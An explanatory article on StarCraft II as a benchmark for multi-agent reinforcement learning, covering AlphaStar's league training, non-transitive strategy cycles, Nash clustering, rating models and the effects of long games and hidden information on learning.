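# StarCraft II as a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning

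## What is StarCraft II, and how do agents learn to play it?

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy video game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. Without taking turns, each player runs an economy while commanding an army and tries to destroy the opponent. Since 2017 the game has also been a benchmark for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error in a world they share with other programs, which are often learning too.

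A commercial game has some practical advantages as a benchmark. Winning is unambiguous, the software runs the same way in every laboratory, and there are plenty of strong human players to compare with. Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues (2017) added in *StarCraft II* that the game's designers made it difficult for people, so researchers cannot tune the challenge to suit their own algorithms. StarCraft II also appears to have no single best strategy. A strategy that easily beats one opponent can lose to another, so an agent's skill can only be judged against specified opponents.

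### A one-on-one game

In the standard competitive format, two players face each other. Each picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different buildings and units and call for different strategies. Both start with a small base and a few workers, on a map with deposits of two resources, minerals and vespene gas. Workers collect these resources, which the player spends on more workers, buildings that produce fighting units, and new technologies. A player loses when all their buildings are destroyed.

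Much of the strategy lies in how to split that spending over time. Extra workers bring in more minerals later but are of little use against an early attack, while a player who puts everything into an early attack is left with a poor economy if it fails. The order in which a player makes the first buildings and units is called the build order, and the player has to commit to much of it before knowing what the opponent is doing. The "fog of war" hides enemy units unless one of the player's own units is close enough to see them, so a player must send a unit across the map to find out what kind of army is coming.

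A game lasts from a few minutes to an hour. Human players typically issue 30 to 300 commands a minute, and professionals often go above 500 in bursts. Some of those commands carry out large decisions, such as opening a second base (macromanagement), and many more steer individual units in a fight (micromanagement).

### PySC2

In August 2017 Blizzard and DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, released tools that let programs play the game. Blizzard built the interface through which a program starts a game, reads its state and sends commands. DeepMind built PySC2, an open-source Python layer that adapts this interface for learning agents. PySC2 shows an agent the map as a stack of coarse grids (one for terrain height, one for who owns which unit, and so on) and lets it act through about 300 functions modelled on a human's clicks and key presses. The release also included small practice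 tasks and, according to DeepMind (2017), 65,000 anonymised recordings of human games, with several hundred thousand more to follow within weeks.

### Learning from wins and losses

An agent is one trained player. It chooses actions using its policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action based on what the agent has observed. In this research, the policy is usually a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers.

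Reinforcement learning does so by means of a reward. In the full game the natural reward is the result: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss, and nothing before the end. One common family of methods, actor-critic learning, uses it in the following way. While the agent plays, a second output of the network predicts how the game will end, on the same scale from −1 to +1. After the game, for each action *a* that the agent took in situation *s*, the method shifts the network's numbers in the direction

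(G − V(s)) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here G is the result, V(s) is the prediction, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave to the action. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. If the agent wins from a position it had rated as even, G − V is 1 − 0 = 1, and the action becomes more likely. If it had already rated the position at 0.9, the difference is only 0.1 and little changes. A loss from that position gives −1.9, which makes the action much less likely.

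This procedure does not identify which actions mattered. A win rewards the blunders in a game along with the good decisions, and only averaging over a great many games separates them. An agent that never wins has no winning play to reinforce. Vinyals and colleagues met this problem in 2017, when they trained three network designs against the easiest of the game's built-in scripted opponents. None learned to win a single game. The most successful one learned to lift Terran buildings off the ground and move them out of range, which often let it survive until the 30-minute limit and draw. When the researchers based the reward on the game's running score, which credits a player for resources, units and buildings, instead of the result, most agents kept their first workers mining and built nothing.

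DeepMind's AlphaStar consists of neural-network agents, one for each race, that first learned to imitate recorded human games and then improved by reinforcement learning against one another. In 2019 it played anonymously on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, with limits on its view of the map and its rate of action. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues reported in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that it reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races, with ratings above those of 99.8% of ranked human players.

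### Choosing the opponents

What an agent learns depends on its opponents. The game's built-in opponents follow handwritten rules and use a narrow range of strategies, so an agent can learn to beat them with tricks that would fail against anyone else. Researchers therefore often use self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so that its opponents get stronger as it does.

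Agents trained by self-play can go in circles, a well-known weakness that DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) illustrates with rock-paper-scissors. If the current agent prefers rock, its successor learns to play paper, and the next one learns scissors. Each version beats the one before it, but the third round of training brings the agent back to rock. One remedy is to train against all the earlier versions instead of only the latest, so that a new agent has to keep beating the old ones.

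Another approach is to train several agents side by side. A population is a set of agents that researchers train or score together, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, presents training against a population as a generalisation of self-play. A population can also act as a single player by using a mixture, a rule that picks one agent at random, with stated probabilities, before each game. The opponent may know the probabilities but not the pick. Game theorists call this setting a "meta-game". *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a definition in which each player's only move is to choose a policy, so a StarCraft II match with thousands of commands is reduced to one choice per player and one result.

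A best response is the strategy that does best on average against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to a player who always chooses rock is paper. If the player tosses a coin to choose between rock and scissors, the best response is rock, which wins half its games and draws the rest, whereas paper wins half and loses half, and scissors never wins. No one can calculate a best response in StarCraft II exactly, so researchers hold the opponents fixed, train an agent against them for a long time and treat the result as an approximation. In the AlphaStar paper, Vinyals and colleagues describe the reinforcement-learning step as computing a best response to a mixture of opponents.

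### The win-rate matrix

To compare many agents at once, researchers play them against each other and collect the results in a table. A win-rate matrix gives the probability that each row agent beats each column agent. Here is the one for rock-paper-scissors, with a draw counted as half a win:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Scissors** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

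For StarCraft II agents, the entries are estimates from repeated games, and many fall between the extremes. The rows and columns can hold different agents. Often the rows are a population and the columns are a test set, a fixed set of opponents that researchers use to score the population but not to train it.

Many papers fill the table with payoffs instead of win rates. In the lecture slides *Multiagent Learning I*, for instance, the rock-paper-scissors matrix has 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The payoff is twice the win rate minus one, so a payoff of zero means an even match, whereas a win rate of zero means a defeat in every game.

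A game is non-transitive if strategy A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. In a transitive game, strategies can be ranked from worst to best, and each beats everything below it. The Elo ratings used in chess assume a strong form of transitivity, in which each player has one number and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. No three numbers work for rock-paper-scissors, because rock's would have to be higher than scissors', scissors' higher than paper's, and paper's higher than rock's. *Pick Your Battles* (Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) proved that where such ratings hold, a small improvement against one opponent never makes an agent worse against another. In a non-transitive game it can. For example, training against rock moves an agent towards paper, which makes it more likely to lose to scissors.

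If every fixed choice loses to something, a player does better to mix. Say the row player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities *r*, *p* and *s*. From the columns of the table, the player's win rate is

- 0.5*r* + *p* against rock,
- 0.5*p* + *s* against paper,
- *r* + 0.5*s* against scissors.

These three scores add up to 1.5(*r* + *p* + *s*), which is 1.5, so they average 0.5 whatever the mixture. Any mixture that scores above 0.5 against one choice must therefore score below 0.5 against another. For example, a player who picks rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, scores only 0.375 against an opponent who always picks paper. Choosing each option a third of the time is the only mixture that scores 0.5 against all three.

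When both players use that mixture, neither can gain by changing alone. A pair of mixtures with this property is called a Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, who proved that every finite game has at least one. Because of that proof, *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) treats an equilibrium as a reasonable goal for self-play. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium mixture is also useful for scoring agents, because no other mixture does better against its own worst opponent.

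The average is a much weaker guide. A player who always chooses rock averages 0.5 across the three columns, the same as the equilibrium mixture, but loses every game to paper.

### Two things called a StarCraft II benchmark

StarCraft II is "multi-agent" on two levels, as Vinyals and colleagues noted when they released the 2017 tools. Players compete with each other, and each player can command hundreds of units that have to work together. Researchers have built benchmarks for both levels and may describe work on either as multi-agent reinforcement learning in StarCraft II.

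In the full competitive game, one agent controls a whole side's economy and army for the entire game, against another player who does the same. The alternative is a small cooperative battle, and the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is the best-known collection of these. SMAC has no economy. Each unit is a separate agent, and the team has to win one fight against units controlled by the game's scripted AI. A team that masters such a fight learns coordination and micromanagement, but it does not have to choose a build order or deal with an opponent who adapts.

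A big reason the smaller tasks are popular is that the full game takes so much computation to learn. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) considers a system like AlphaStar infeasible for most researchers to reproduce, and cites an estimate that such a system needs more than a trillion steps of interaction with the game. But strategies that beat one another in a circle, and opponents that a whole population fails to beat, are problems of competitive play, and the evidence on them comes mostly from the few groups that had the resources to work on the full game. From here on, "StarCraft II" on its own means the full one-on-one game.

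## Do StarCraft II strategies really beat each other in circles?

They do, but how often depends on which players one compares. AlphaStar's training produced millions of cycles involving specialist agents, which learned to attack the weaknesses of others, but only about 200 among its all-round agents. The match records of human professionals also contain results that a single skill rating cannot explain. Some researchers still describe StarCraft II as mostly transitive, which can be consistent with these findings because a game can have both a clear overall ranking and many cycles.

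### What one number per player can express

The Elo model turns the gap between two players' ratings into an exact win probability. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues used for their agents, player *i*, with rating r_i, beats player *j*, with rating r_j, with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each win half their games. A lead of 400 points gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 800 points gives 88%. (Chess ratings use 10 in place of e, which makes a 400-point lead worth 91%.)

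The model is easier to follow in odds, the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, because odds multiply along a chain of players. If A beats B in 70% of games, A's odds are 7 to 3. If B also beats C in 70% of games, the ratings fix A's odds against C at 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a win rate of 84%.

Now suppose that C in fact beats A in 70% of games. A win rate of 70% corresponds to a rating gap of about 339 points, so the three results require

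- r_A − r_B = 339,
- r_B − r_C = 339,
- r_C − r_A = 339.

The left-hand sides add up to zero, because each rating is added once and subtracted once, but the right-hand sides add up to 1,017, so no ratings can satisfy all three equations. The closest fit gives A, B and C the same rating, so it predicts an even match every time.

A game is transitive, or "monotone" in some papers, if its players can be ranked so that each is favoured against everyone below. It does not matter how strongly they are favoured. Every game that fits the Elo model is transitive, but many transitive games do not fit it.

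*On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes a family of three-player games that Elo fits poorly even though they contain no cycles. Suppose player 1 beats each of the others in 55% of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. The correct order is 1, 2, 3. But player 2 wins more games overall because it beats player 3 so often, so the best-fitting Elo ratings put player 2 first and predict that it wins 61% of its games against player 1, when it actually wins 45%. A poor fit to Elo is therefore not enough to show that players beat each other in circles.

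### Cycles in the AlphaStar league

The most direct evidence about StarCraft II comes from the AlphaStar league, a pool of agents that trained against one another. Twelve agents were learning at any time. Three were "main agents", one for each race, trained to be strong against every opponent. The other nine were exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. Each learner periodically added frozen copies of itself to the pool, and after 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

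Vinyals and colleagues searched the win-rate matrix of these players for cycles of three agents in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and around 200 that involved only main agents. Their published figure shows only Protoss-versus-Protoss games, but the counts cover the full matrix.

The 70% threshold matters because win rates estimated from a limited number of games are noisy. If three agents are equally strong, chance decides which one appears stronger in each pairing. Two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so a quarter of such trios would look like rock-paper-scissors by chance alone. Equally strong agents rarely show a 70% win rate by chance unless the number of games is small.

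The raw totals differ by 15,000 to 1, which exaggerates the contrast between the two groups. Nine hundred players form about 121 million trios, and most of those include an exploiter simply because there were more exploiters. If main agents made up a quarter of the league, in line with their share of the twelve learners, they formed about 1.9 million trios among themselves. On that assumption, roughly one in 9,000 of those trios was a cycle, compared with one in 40 of the trios that included an exploiter. With half as many main agents, the rate for their trios would be about one in 1,100, which is still far lower than one in 40.

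Both numbers also reflect how the agents trained. An exploiter could succeed with a narrow trick that beat its targets but failed against other opponents, and such agents easily form cycles. The main agents trained against all past players in the league, which strongly pushed new versions to stop losing to old ones. Their frozen copies also came from only three learners, so they varied much less than 200 or so independent players would. The low count therefore shows that AlphaStar's method produced few strong cycles among its main agents, but not that strong StarCraft II strategies rarely form them in general.

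Some scripted bots, which don't use neural networks, also beat one another in circles in the original StarCraft, the 1998 predecessor of StarCraft II. In *Rock, Paper, StarCraft*, Tavares, Azpúrua and colleagues (2021) took a set of bots from a 2015 tournament and treated the choice of bot as a game in itself. If one bot had beaten all the others, it would always have been the right choice. They compared several ways of choosing, including the Nash equilibrium mixture. Their results suggest that departing from the equilibrium is worthwhile when the opponent chooses badly, as in rock-paper-scissors tournaments between computer programs.

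### The spinning top

The gap between the exploiters and the main agents fits a more general idea about games. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that the games people enjoy share two features. Practice must improve results, which requires a strong transitive element, with better players beating worse ones. The games must also allow a variety of styles, so that players of similar skill can have lopsided records against each other.

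"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues that strategies beat each other in circles most often at middling skill, where there are many ways to play moderately well, each with its own weaknesses. Near the top, fewer strategies remain viable and the result depends more on skill than on style. There is also less cycling at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything. Plotted with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width, the game has the shape of a spinning top. The same paper proves that long games such as StarCraft II contain enormous cycles, but these consist of strange, weak strategies that no human would play.

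To measure the shape, Czarnecki and colleagues needed to separate skill from cycling in a table of results. Their method, Nash clustering, works as follows:

1. Find the equilibrium mixture for the whole table.
2. Put every strategy that this mixture uses with more than zero probability into the first cluster.
3. Remove those strategies, find the equilibrium mixture for the remaining ones, and let it define the second cluster.
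4. Repeat until no strategies are left.

When a table has several equilibria, the method picks the one that spreads probability most evenly. A strategy's skill is its cluster's position in the sequence, and the cluster's size measures how much cycling there is at that level.

In a group of five agents, one might be an expert that beats everyone, one a beginner that loses to everyone, and the other three might beat each other in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors. The first equilibrium puts all its weight on the expert, so the expert is a cluster of one. Without the expert, the equilibrium puts a third of its weight on each of the three middle agents, so they form the second cluster. The beginner forms the third. The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which make a small spinning top. In a monotone game with no ties, every cluster would have one member.

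Czarnecki and colleagues proved that the right mixture of agents from an earlier cluster at least breaks even against any later cluster. A single agent from the earlier cluster may still lose to a single agent from the later one, so the order of the clusters is looser than a ranking of individual agents.

A second measure counts cycles. One makes a table with a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 elsewhere, then multiplies the table by itself twice as a matrix. Each diagonal entry of the result is the number of three-agent cycles through that agent. The method fails for longer cycles because it also counts routes that visit the same agent more than once. Any win rate above 50% counts as a win here, so the measure is much more sensitive to noise than AlphaStar's 70% rule.

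Czarnecki and colleagues applied these measures to eight small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. For each game, they created up to 2,000 players by varying how far ahead standard search programs searched and how they made random choices. Some of the programs were designed to lose. The clusters were largest at medium skill levels in all eight games. In Blotto, a theoretical game in which players divide troops among battlefields, the clusters instead kept growing as skill increased.

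For StarCraft II, the ninth game, the researchers ran no new matches and used the results of AlphaStar's 900 league players. The same shape appeared, but they warned in an appendix that it describes the geometry produced by AlphaStar's training, and not necessarily that of StarCraft II. The table has a narrow bottom even though no AlphaStar agent tried to lose. This is because each new agent trained to beat the earlier ones, while the earliest agents never had the chance to learn to defend themselves and so lost to nearly every other agent. The cycles appeared later, as exploiters joined the league. The researchers would expect a more even sample of weak strategies to produce a cone that narrows towards the top.

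Random noise in estimated win rates may account for some of the clusters' size. When Czarnecki and colleagues added noise to artificial games in which Elo ratings determined the results, the clusters grew considerably, even though the underlying games had no cycles.

The best-known test of the idea on human players, *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021), used more than a billion online games and found that both cluster sizes and cycle counts peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700. This support is weaker than it looks, because the "strategies" in the paper's table are ranges of ratings, each of which combines many people with different styles. Where two ranges had no recorded games against each other, the researchers also filled the gap with the Elo prediction, which cannot create a cycle by itself. Gaps are most likely at very high and very low ratings,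 where players are scarce, so filling them this way may explain some of the decline on either side of the peak.

### The case for calling the game transitive

Bertrand and colleagues take a different view of real games, as the title of their paper makes plain. They accept that Elo predicts many results badly, but put a good part of the failure down to its rule for combining odds. Their alternative gives each player two numbers, a strength *s* and a consistency *v*. The logarithm of player *i*'s odds against player *j* is then

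v_i × v_j × (s_i − s_j)

If every *v* is 1, this is the Elo model. If the values differ but are all positive, the stronger player is always the favourite, so no cycle can occur. A player with a low *v* wins narrowly against weaker opponents and loses narrowly to stronger ones. In the earlier puzzle, player 1 beats everyone, but only in 55% of games, because that player has the highest strength and a low consistency.

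Cycles appear when the values of *v* cannot all be made positive. Bertrand and colleagues proved that any table of win rates, once converted to log-odds, is a sum of components of this two-number kind. Each component is either fully transitive or fully cyclic, and at most one can be transitive. They call a game transitive if its largest component is transitive. By this test, the AlphaStar league is mostly transitive, as is Go.

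That finding is compatible with the 3,000,000 cycles, because the test looks only at the largest component and the rest can contain any number of cycles. Even in the raw count, about 97% of the trios in the league did not form a cycle at the 70% level. A ranking would predict the result of a random match between two league players quite well. The other 3% matter to someone who wants an agent that no opponent can reliably beat, since a single counter-strategy is enough to defeat that goal. Much of the dispute over how transitive StarCraft II is depends on which of these two goals a researcher has.

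### Human professionals

The league covers only one family of agents. Human players learn the game separately and develop their own styles, so their results are a useful check, particularly at high skill.

Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, analysed professional StarCraft II matches from 2010 to 2016, fitting their models to data on 1,958 players. They compared an ordinary one-number rating model with a more flexible one that allows for particular matchups between players. On matches held back for testing, the rating model picked the winner 71.3% of the time and the flexible model 76.6%. In men's professional tennis, the flexible model was slightly worse (65.2% against 65.8%). They say their findings agree with what Chen and Joachims found in 2016 with similar StarCraft II data.

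A gain of five percentage points is good evidence that matchups matter among professionals, but some of it may have other causes. The model doesn't account for dates, so a player who improved over the years could seem to have an odd pattern of wins and losses. The tennis records cover an even longer period and show no such gain, so changes in skill probably don't explain all of it. Lee and Chen point to the game's design, particularly the choice among units that counter one another.

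Their most striking figure, an estimate that 70% of all trios of players violate "stochastic transitivity", is much weaker evidence. This condition is far stricter than the absence of cycles, since it requires everyone to do better against a weaker opponent than against a stronger one. The three players in the Elo example violate it without any cycle, because player 3 wins 45% of games against player 1 and only 5% against the weaker player 2. If a table of win rates were filled in at random, 75% of trios would violate the condition. Only 1.9% of the pairs of players in the training data had played each other, so the model extrapolated nearly all the win rates behind the 70% figure.

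Bertrand and colleagues also analyzed human games, using 1.7 million StarCraft II games and 4.7 million online chess games between highly rated players. To reduce noise, they kept only pairs of players who had met many times. Chess came out as fully transitive with more than 80 games per pair, but StarCraft II did not, even with more than 200. They still regard both games as transitive overall, chess more so. They pooled the StarCraft II games regardless of race, so a player who struggles against Zerg would add to the apparent cycling.

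Vinyals and colleagues found that Blizzard's one-number rating system closely predicted the win rates of Battle.net players rated above 6,000, which is around Grandmaster level, and those of AlphaStar. This seems to be evidence against cycles, but the comparison averages over all opponents at a given rating gap, which hides cycles. In rock-paper-scissors, even a player who always chooses rock averages 0.5, as equal ratings would predict. AlphaStar also played anonymously, so its opponents could not prepare a strategy against it.

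AlphaStar's main agents had few strong cycles, but they descended from three learners trained to keep beating their own past versions. Professional players were more varied than these agents, and a single ranking fits them less well than it fits chess players. These differences give some reason to doubt that cycling nearly disappears at the top of StarCraft II. How much cycling remains is harder to say, because neither Lee and Chen nor Bertrand and colleagues counted cycles among professionals using a threshold close to AlphaStar's 70%.

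## What do long games and hidden information add?

Long games and hidden information make a winning counter-strategy much harder to find. Strategies can beat each other in a cycle without either feature, as in rock-paper-scissors, which takes a single move. But an agent that keeps losing to paper can discover scissors by trying it once, while in StarCraft II it may have to get thousands of decisions right before a counter starts to work. It also has to choose much of its plan before it can see the opponent's strategy. A long game does give a player who spots the danger in time a chance to change course.

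### From one choice to thousands

In a one-step game, a strategy is a single choice. Garnelo and colleagues used two such games, Colonel Blotto and a variant of rock-paper-scissors, alongside StarCraft II. In their version of Blotto, two players each divide 100 tokens among seven areas at the same time. Whoever puts more tokens on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. There are about 1.7 billion ways to divide the tokens, but the game ends once both players have chosen.

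When a game has several moves, a strategy has to specify what to do in every situation that might arise, so the number of possible strategies grows very quickly as games get longer. Tic-tac-toe lasts at most nine moves, yet Czarnecki and colleagues put the number of strategies that behave differently at more than 10^567.

StarCraft II games are long. A typical AlphaStar game lasts about ten minutes, according to Vinyals and colleagues, or around 13,000 time-steps of 45 milliseconds each. AlphaStar acts on only some of these steps. Each time it acts, it chooses how long to wait before looking again, on average 370 milliseconds, which gives about 1,600 decisions per game. Oriol Vinyals, the paper's first author, gave a similar figure of about 1,000 moves per game in an online question-and-answer session, or two to three times as many if camera movements count.

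AlphaStar has roughly 10^26 options at each decision. It picks one of several hundred types of action, any subset of its units to carry it out, a target, and when to observe the game next. The subsets account for much of the total, since 50 units can form 2^50, or about 10^15, different groups. The number also depends on the interface. For PySC2, where an agent selects a group and gives it an order in separate steps, Vinyals and colleagues estimated about 10^8 options in 2017. Many options hardly differ, such as sending a unit to one spot or to the spot beside it, so 10^26 greatly overstates a player's real alternatives. Even so, there are too many options for a program to search them all. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, cites an estimate of 10^1685 possible states for StarCraft and concludes that standard exact planning is not feasible.

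### An early attack on a greedy economy

Suppose a Terran player spends early income on two extra command centres, the buildings that train workers, while the Zerg opponent prepares an early attack with roaches and banelings, two kinds of ground unit. The Terran player will be far richer in a few minutes but has little to fight with, and the Zerg player has given up some economic growth for an army.

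The most extreme attacks commit a player even further. Wayward Strategy's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love The Timing Attack* (2015) describes the Zerg rush, in which the player abandons the economy to get cheap, fast units into the enemy base before any defences are up. Players call this "all-in" because the attacker has little to fall back on if the first attack fails.

When the Terran player sends a unit to scout through the fog of war, the opponent's buildings are often the best clue to what is coming. Simon Dor's *Decoding and Foreseeing* (2024) gives an example from the original StarCraft, where a Protoss player needs three particular buildings before training a flying unit called the Arbiter. An opponent who sees those buildings knows that Arbiters may follow. But the buildings appear only after the Protoss player has spent resources on them, and a worker sent to look for them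 gathers no minerals while scouting.

*On Preparation and Build Orders*, a guide for players, says that a Terran who knows about the attack can still defend solidly with only a tank or two and some bunkers. It also warns that a player can lose because of the two opening builds before seeing anything, though some openings avoid that risk.

A small table shows what scouting can be worth. The entries are made-up chances that the Terran player wins:

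| Terran's plan | Zerg attacks early | Zerg builds an economy |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy** | 20% | 60% |
| **Safe** | 70% | 40% |
| **Greedy, then scout and adapt** | 50% | 58% |

Without scouting, the Terran player gets the best guaranteed win rate by randomly choosing the greedy plan three times in seven and the safe plan the rest of the time. This wins 48.6% of games whatever Zerg does. A player who always scouts wins at least 50%, even though the information comes too late to match the safe plan's 70% against the attack. If the information came later still, and scouting won only 45% against the attack, the random mix without scouting would guarantee a higher win rate than always scouting.

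In rock-paper-scissors, no single choice is as hard to exploit as a mixture of all three, but in a long game one agent can hold several answers and pick among them as it learns what the opponent is doing. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a study of league training with an open-source system, reports that its main agent did this. The agent produced more Overseers, which can detect hidden units, when its opponent made burrowing Lurkers, and many Hydralisks, which can shoot upwards, against flying Mutalisks. It won more than half its games against almost every earlier agent in its league, though not against a few of the newest exploiters. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Modular Architecture for StarCraft II with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an agent that follows one build order whatever its opponent does can be highly exploitable.

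### Learning from a late defeat

A greedy opening, which favors economy over defense, may cause a defeat minutes later. At AlphaStar's pace, an agent makes nearly 500 decisions in three minutes, and it receives the reward after all of them. Actor-critic learning adjusts each action by the difference between the result and a prediction of that result. Hidden information makes the prediction less accurate, and a poor prediction attributes the defeat to the wrong actions.

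Suppose the Terran agent loses after rating its position as even because it could not see the attack coming. The result is −1 and the prediction was 0, so every action in those three minutes gets an adjustment of −1, including sensible attempts to defend. A prediction that used both sides' observations might have dropped to −0.8 once the greedy plan was under way. The greedy decision, made when the position was still even, would then get the full −1, and the later actions would get only −0.2.

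During AlphaStar's training, the part of the network that predicts the result also received the opponent's observations. The policy did not, so the agent still had to play with hidden information. Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect on one map, with Protoss on both sides, by training agents against fixed opponents. The average win rate was 82% with the extra observations and 22% without them. Since the agent had no more information while it played, the difference suggests that hidden information hinders learning as well as play.

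Lee and colleagues dealt with the delay by changing the reward. They found that wins and losses alone gave too little feedback, so they used supply, a measure of the size of a player's forces. If *d*_t is the agent's supply minus its opponent's at time *t*, the reward at each step is

r_t = d_t − d_{t−1}

These rewards add up to the difference in supply at the end of the game, because the intermediate terms cancel. The agent gets feedback within seconds, but maximizing this reward is not quite the same as winning. Workers also count towards supply, so an agent that builds many workers and too few army units can score well until its opponent attacks.

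They also reduced the number of decisions the agent had to learn. One neural network decided what to build every five seconds and another decided where to send the army every ten, while scripts handled the workers and the fighting. At that rate, a ten-minute game has about 120 building decisions and 60 army decisions, and a fixed script made the building decisions for the first two minutes. The agent trained mostly without fog. With the fog switched on, a separate scouting module estimated what the agent could not see, and the agent still won at least 87% of its Zerg-versus-Zerg games against the game's "Harder" scripted opponent. Such opponents use a narrow range of strategies, so these wins are weak evidence of how well the agent would scout an opponent who hides a plan.

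### Why a better plan can lose at first

Delayed reward also stops agents from discovering new strategies. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to build ground units and control them well in a fight. Air units might work better against some opponents, but the agent will probably do worse than usual in any game where it tries them. It has to spend resources on a new production building, which leaves it with a smaller ground army, and it does not know how to use the air units once it has them. The agent loses, and training makes it less likely to repeat any of the steps it took.

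To benefit from the air units, the agent would have to build them at a sensible time and control them competently, which takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps. Random variation almost never produces such a sequence. In AlphaStar's training data, a build order consists of the first 20 buildings and units. If an agent had a 10% chance of making each unfamiliar choice, it would complete even the build order alone only about once in 10^20 games.

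In StarCraft II, many losing strategies can lie between two good ones, so an agent that improves by small steps will turn back before it reaches the second. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't have this barrier, because a player who accidentally plays scissors instead of rock has already tried the whole new strategy and learns the result at once.

AlphaStar overcame this exploration problem by imitating human players. Its agents started from recorded human games, and some later earned extra reward during training for following a build order taken from those games. In a simplified experiment, the full method reached an Elo rating of 1,540, compared with 149 without human data. On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0, and the game's "Very Easy" opponent has 418. The result fits the air-unit argument well, although human data helps with more than exploration.

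Quick attacks need fewer correct decisions to succeed. This may be one reason why agents early in the AlphaStar league favoured risky rushes, which DeepMind reported in 2019. These rushes used Photon Cannons (defensive buildings that can be placed near the enemy's base) or Dark Templars (permanently invisible units). Later agents dropped them for strategies such as training extra workers to build a stronger economy. The rushes may also have worked because the other early agents could not yet defend against them.

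### Strategies that send signals

Long games also contain cycles too large for one-step games to match easily. Czarnecki and colleagues proved this by treating moves as messages. They call a game *n*-bit communicative if each player can send the other *n* bits through their moves while a win and a loss are both still possible. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question, so *n* bits can distinguish 2^n messages.

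In StarCraft II, for instance, two players could each bring a worker to the middle of the map, where they can see one another. Stepping left or right sends one bit. Two steps send two bits, which is enough for four messages. The proof turns these messages into a cycle as follows:

1. Give each of the four strategies a number from 1 to 4, and let it signal that number with its worker's first two steps.
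2. Write down any table of results for the four strategies. The only requirement is that if one strategy wins a pairing, the other loses it.
3. Build the same table into every strategy. After the signals, each player knows both numbers and can look up who is supposed to win.
4. The player who is supposed to lose stops defending, and the other destroys all their buildings.

The strategies then reproduce the table exactly, whatever it contains. To get a cycle, let each strategy beat all those with lower numbers, except that 4 loses to 1:

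| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | even | loses | loses | wins |
| **2** | wins | even | loses | loses |
| **3** | wins | wins | even | loses |
| **4** | loses | wins | wins | even |

Here 4 beats 3, 3 beats 2, 2 beats 1, and 1 beats 4. The same construction works for any number of bits, so an *n*-bit communicative game has a cycle of 2^n strategies, rounded down to a whole number.

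In a one-step game, the first move settles the result and leaves no chance to signal, so *n* is 0. The theorem then guarantees only a single strategy, which is not a cycle. Rock-paper-scissors is a one-step game with a cycle of three, so 2^n is a minimum, and longer cycles can exist without signalling. For tic-tac-toe, Czarnecki and colleagues calculated *n* as 5.58, which guarantees a cycle of at least 47 strategies. For Go, they showed that *n* is at least 1,000 bits.

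The paper gives a minimum of 36,000 bits for ten minutes of StarCraft, Dota or Quake, which is equivalent to 60 yes-or-no signals a second. According to the response to its reviewers, this figure assumes 15 actions a second, a rate that an earlier project had used for Quake III, a shooting game. At that rate, each action would have to carry four bits.

These assumptions do not fit StarCraft II very closely. At its faster speed the game updates 22.4 times a second, or 13,440 times in ten minutes. AlphaStar could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 2,640 in ten minutes, so each action would have to carry almost 14 bits. A move order can carry 16 bits, because it can target any of 65,536 locations, but the opponent would have to see exactly where the unit went. Signalling for all ten minutes would also leave no time to destroy the loser's buildings. The conclusion still holds with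 far fewer bits, though. If each action carried one visible bit, even half of AlphaStar's allowance would give a cycle of more than 10^397 strategies.

### Would trained agents play such strategies?

Training agents to win probably would not produce the players in this construction, because those players lose on purpose. An agent gets a reward of −1 whenever it gives a game away, so training pushes it to stop. Czarnecki and colleagues place these weak strategies in the wide middle of the spinning top, but the proof does not require these strategies to play badly against everyone. A strong agent could signal briefly at the start and then play normally against any opponent that did not know the code. It would still deliberately lose to anyone who copied the right signal, so it would be easy to exploit.

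A game can contain a long cycle of strategies, each beating the next, even if its best strategies are unbeatable. Tic-tac-toe has a cycle of 47 strategies, but each loses to another in the cycle, so none of them is unbeatable. Likewise, a proof that StarCraft II contains enormous cycles does not show whether its strongest strategies form a cycle.

A reviewer of the paper pointed out that the same trick should work in almost any game with enough moves, even if someone assigned the final results at random, so long cycles cannot be what makes games interesting to people. Czarnecki and colleagues replied that these cycles are only one feature of the spinning top and do not produce its shape by themselves.

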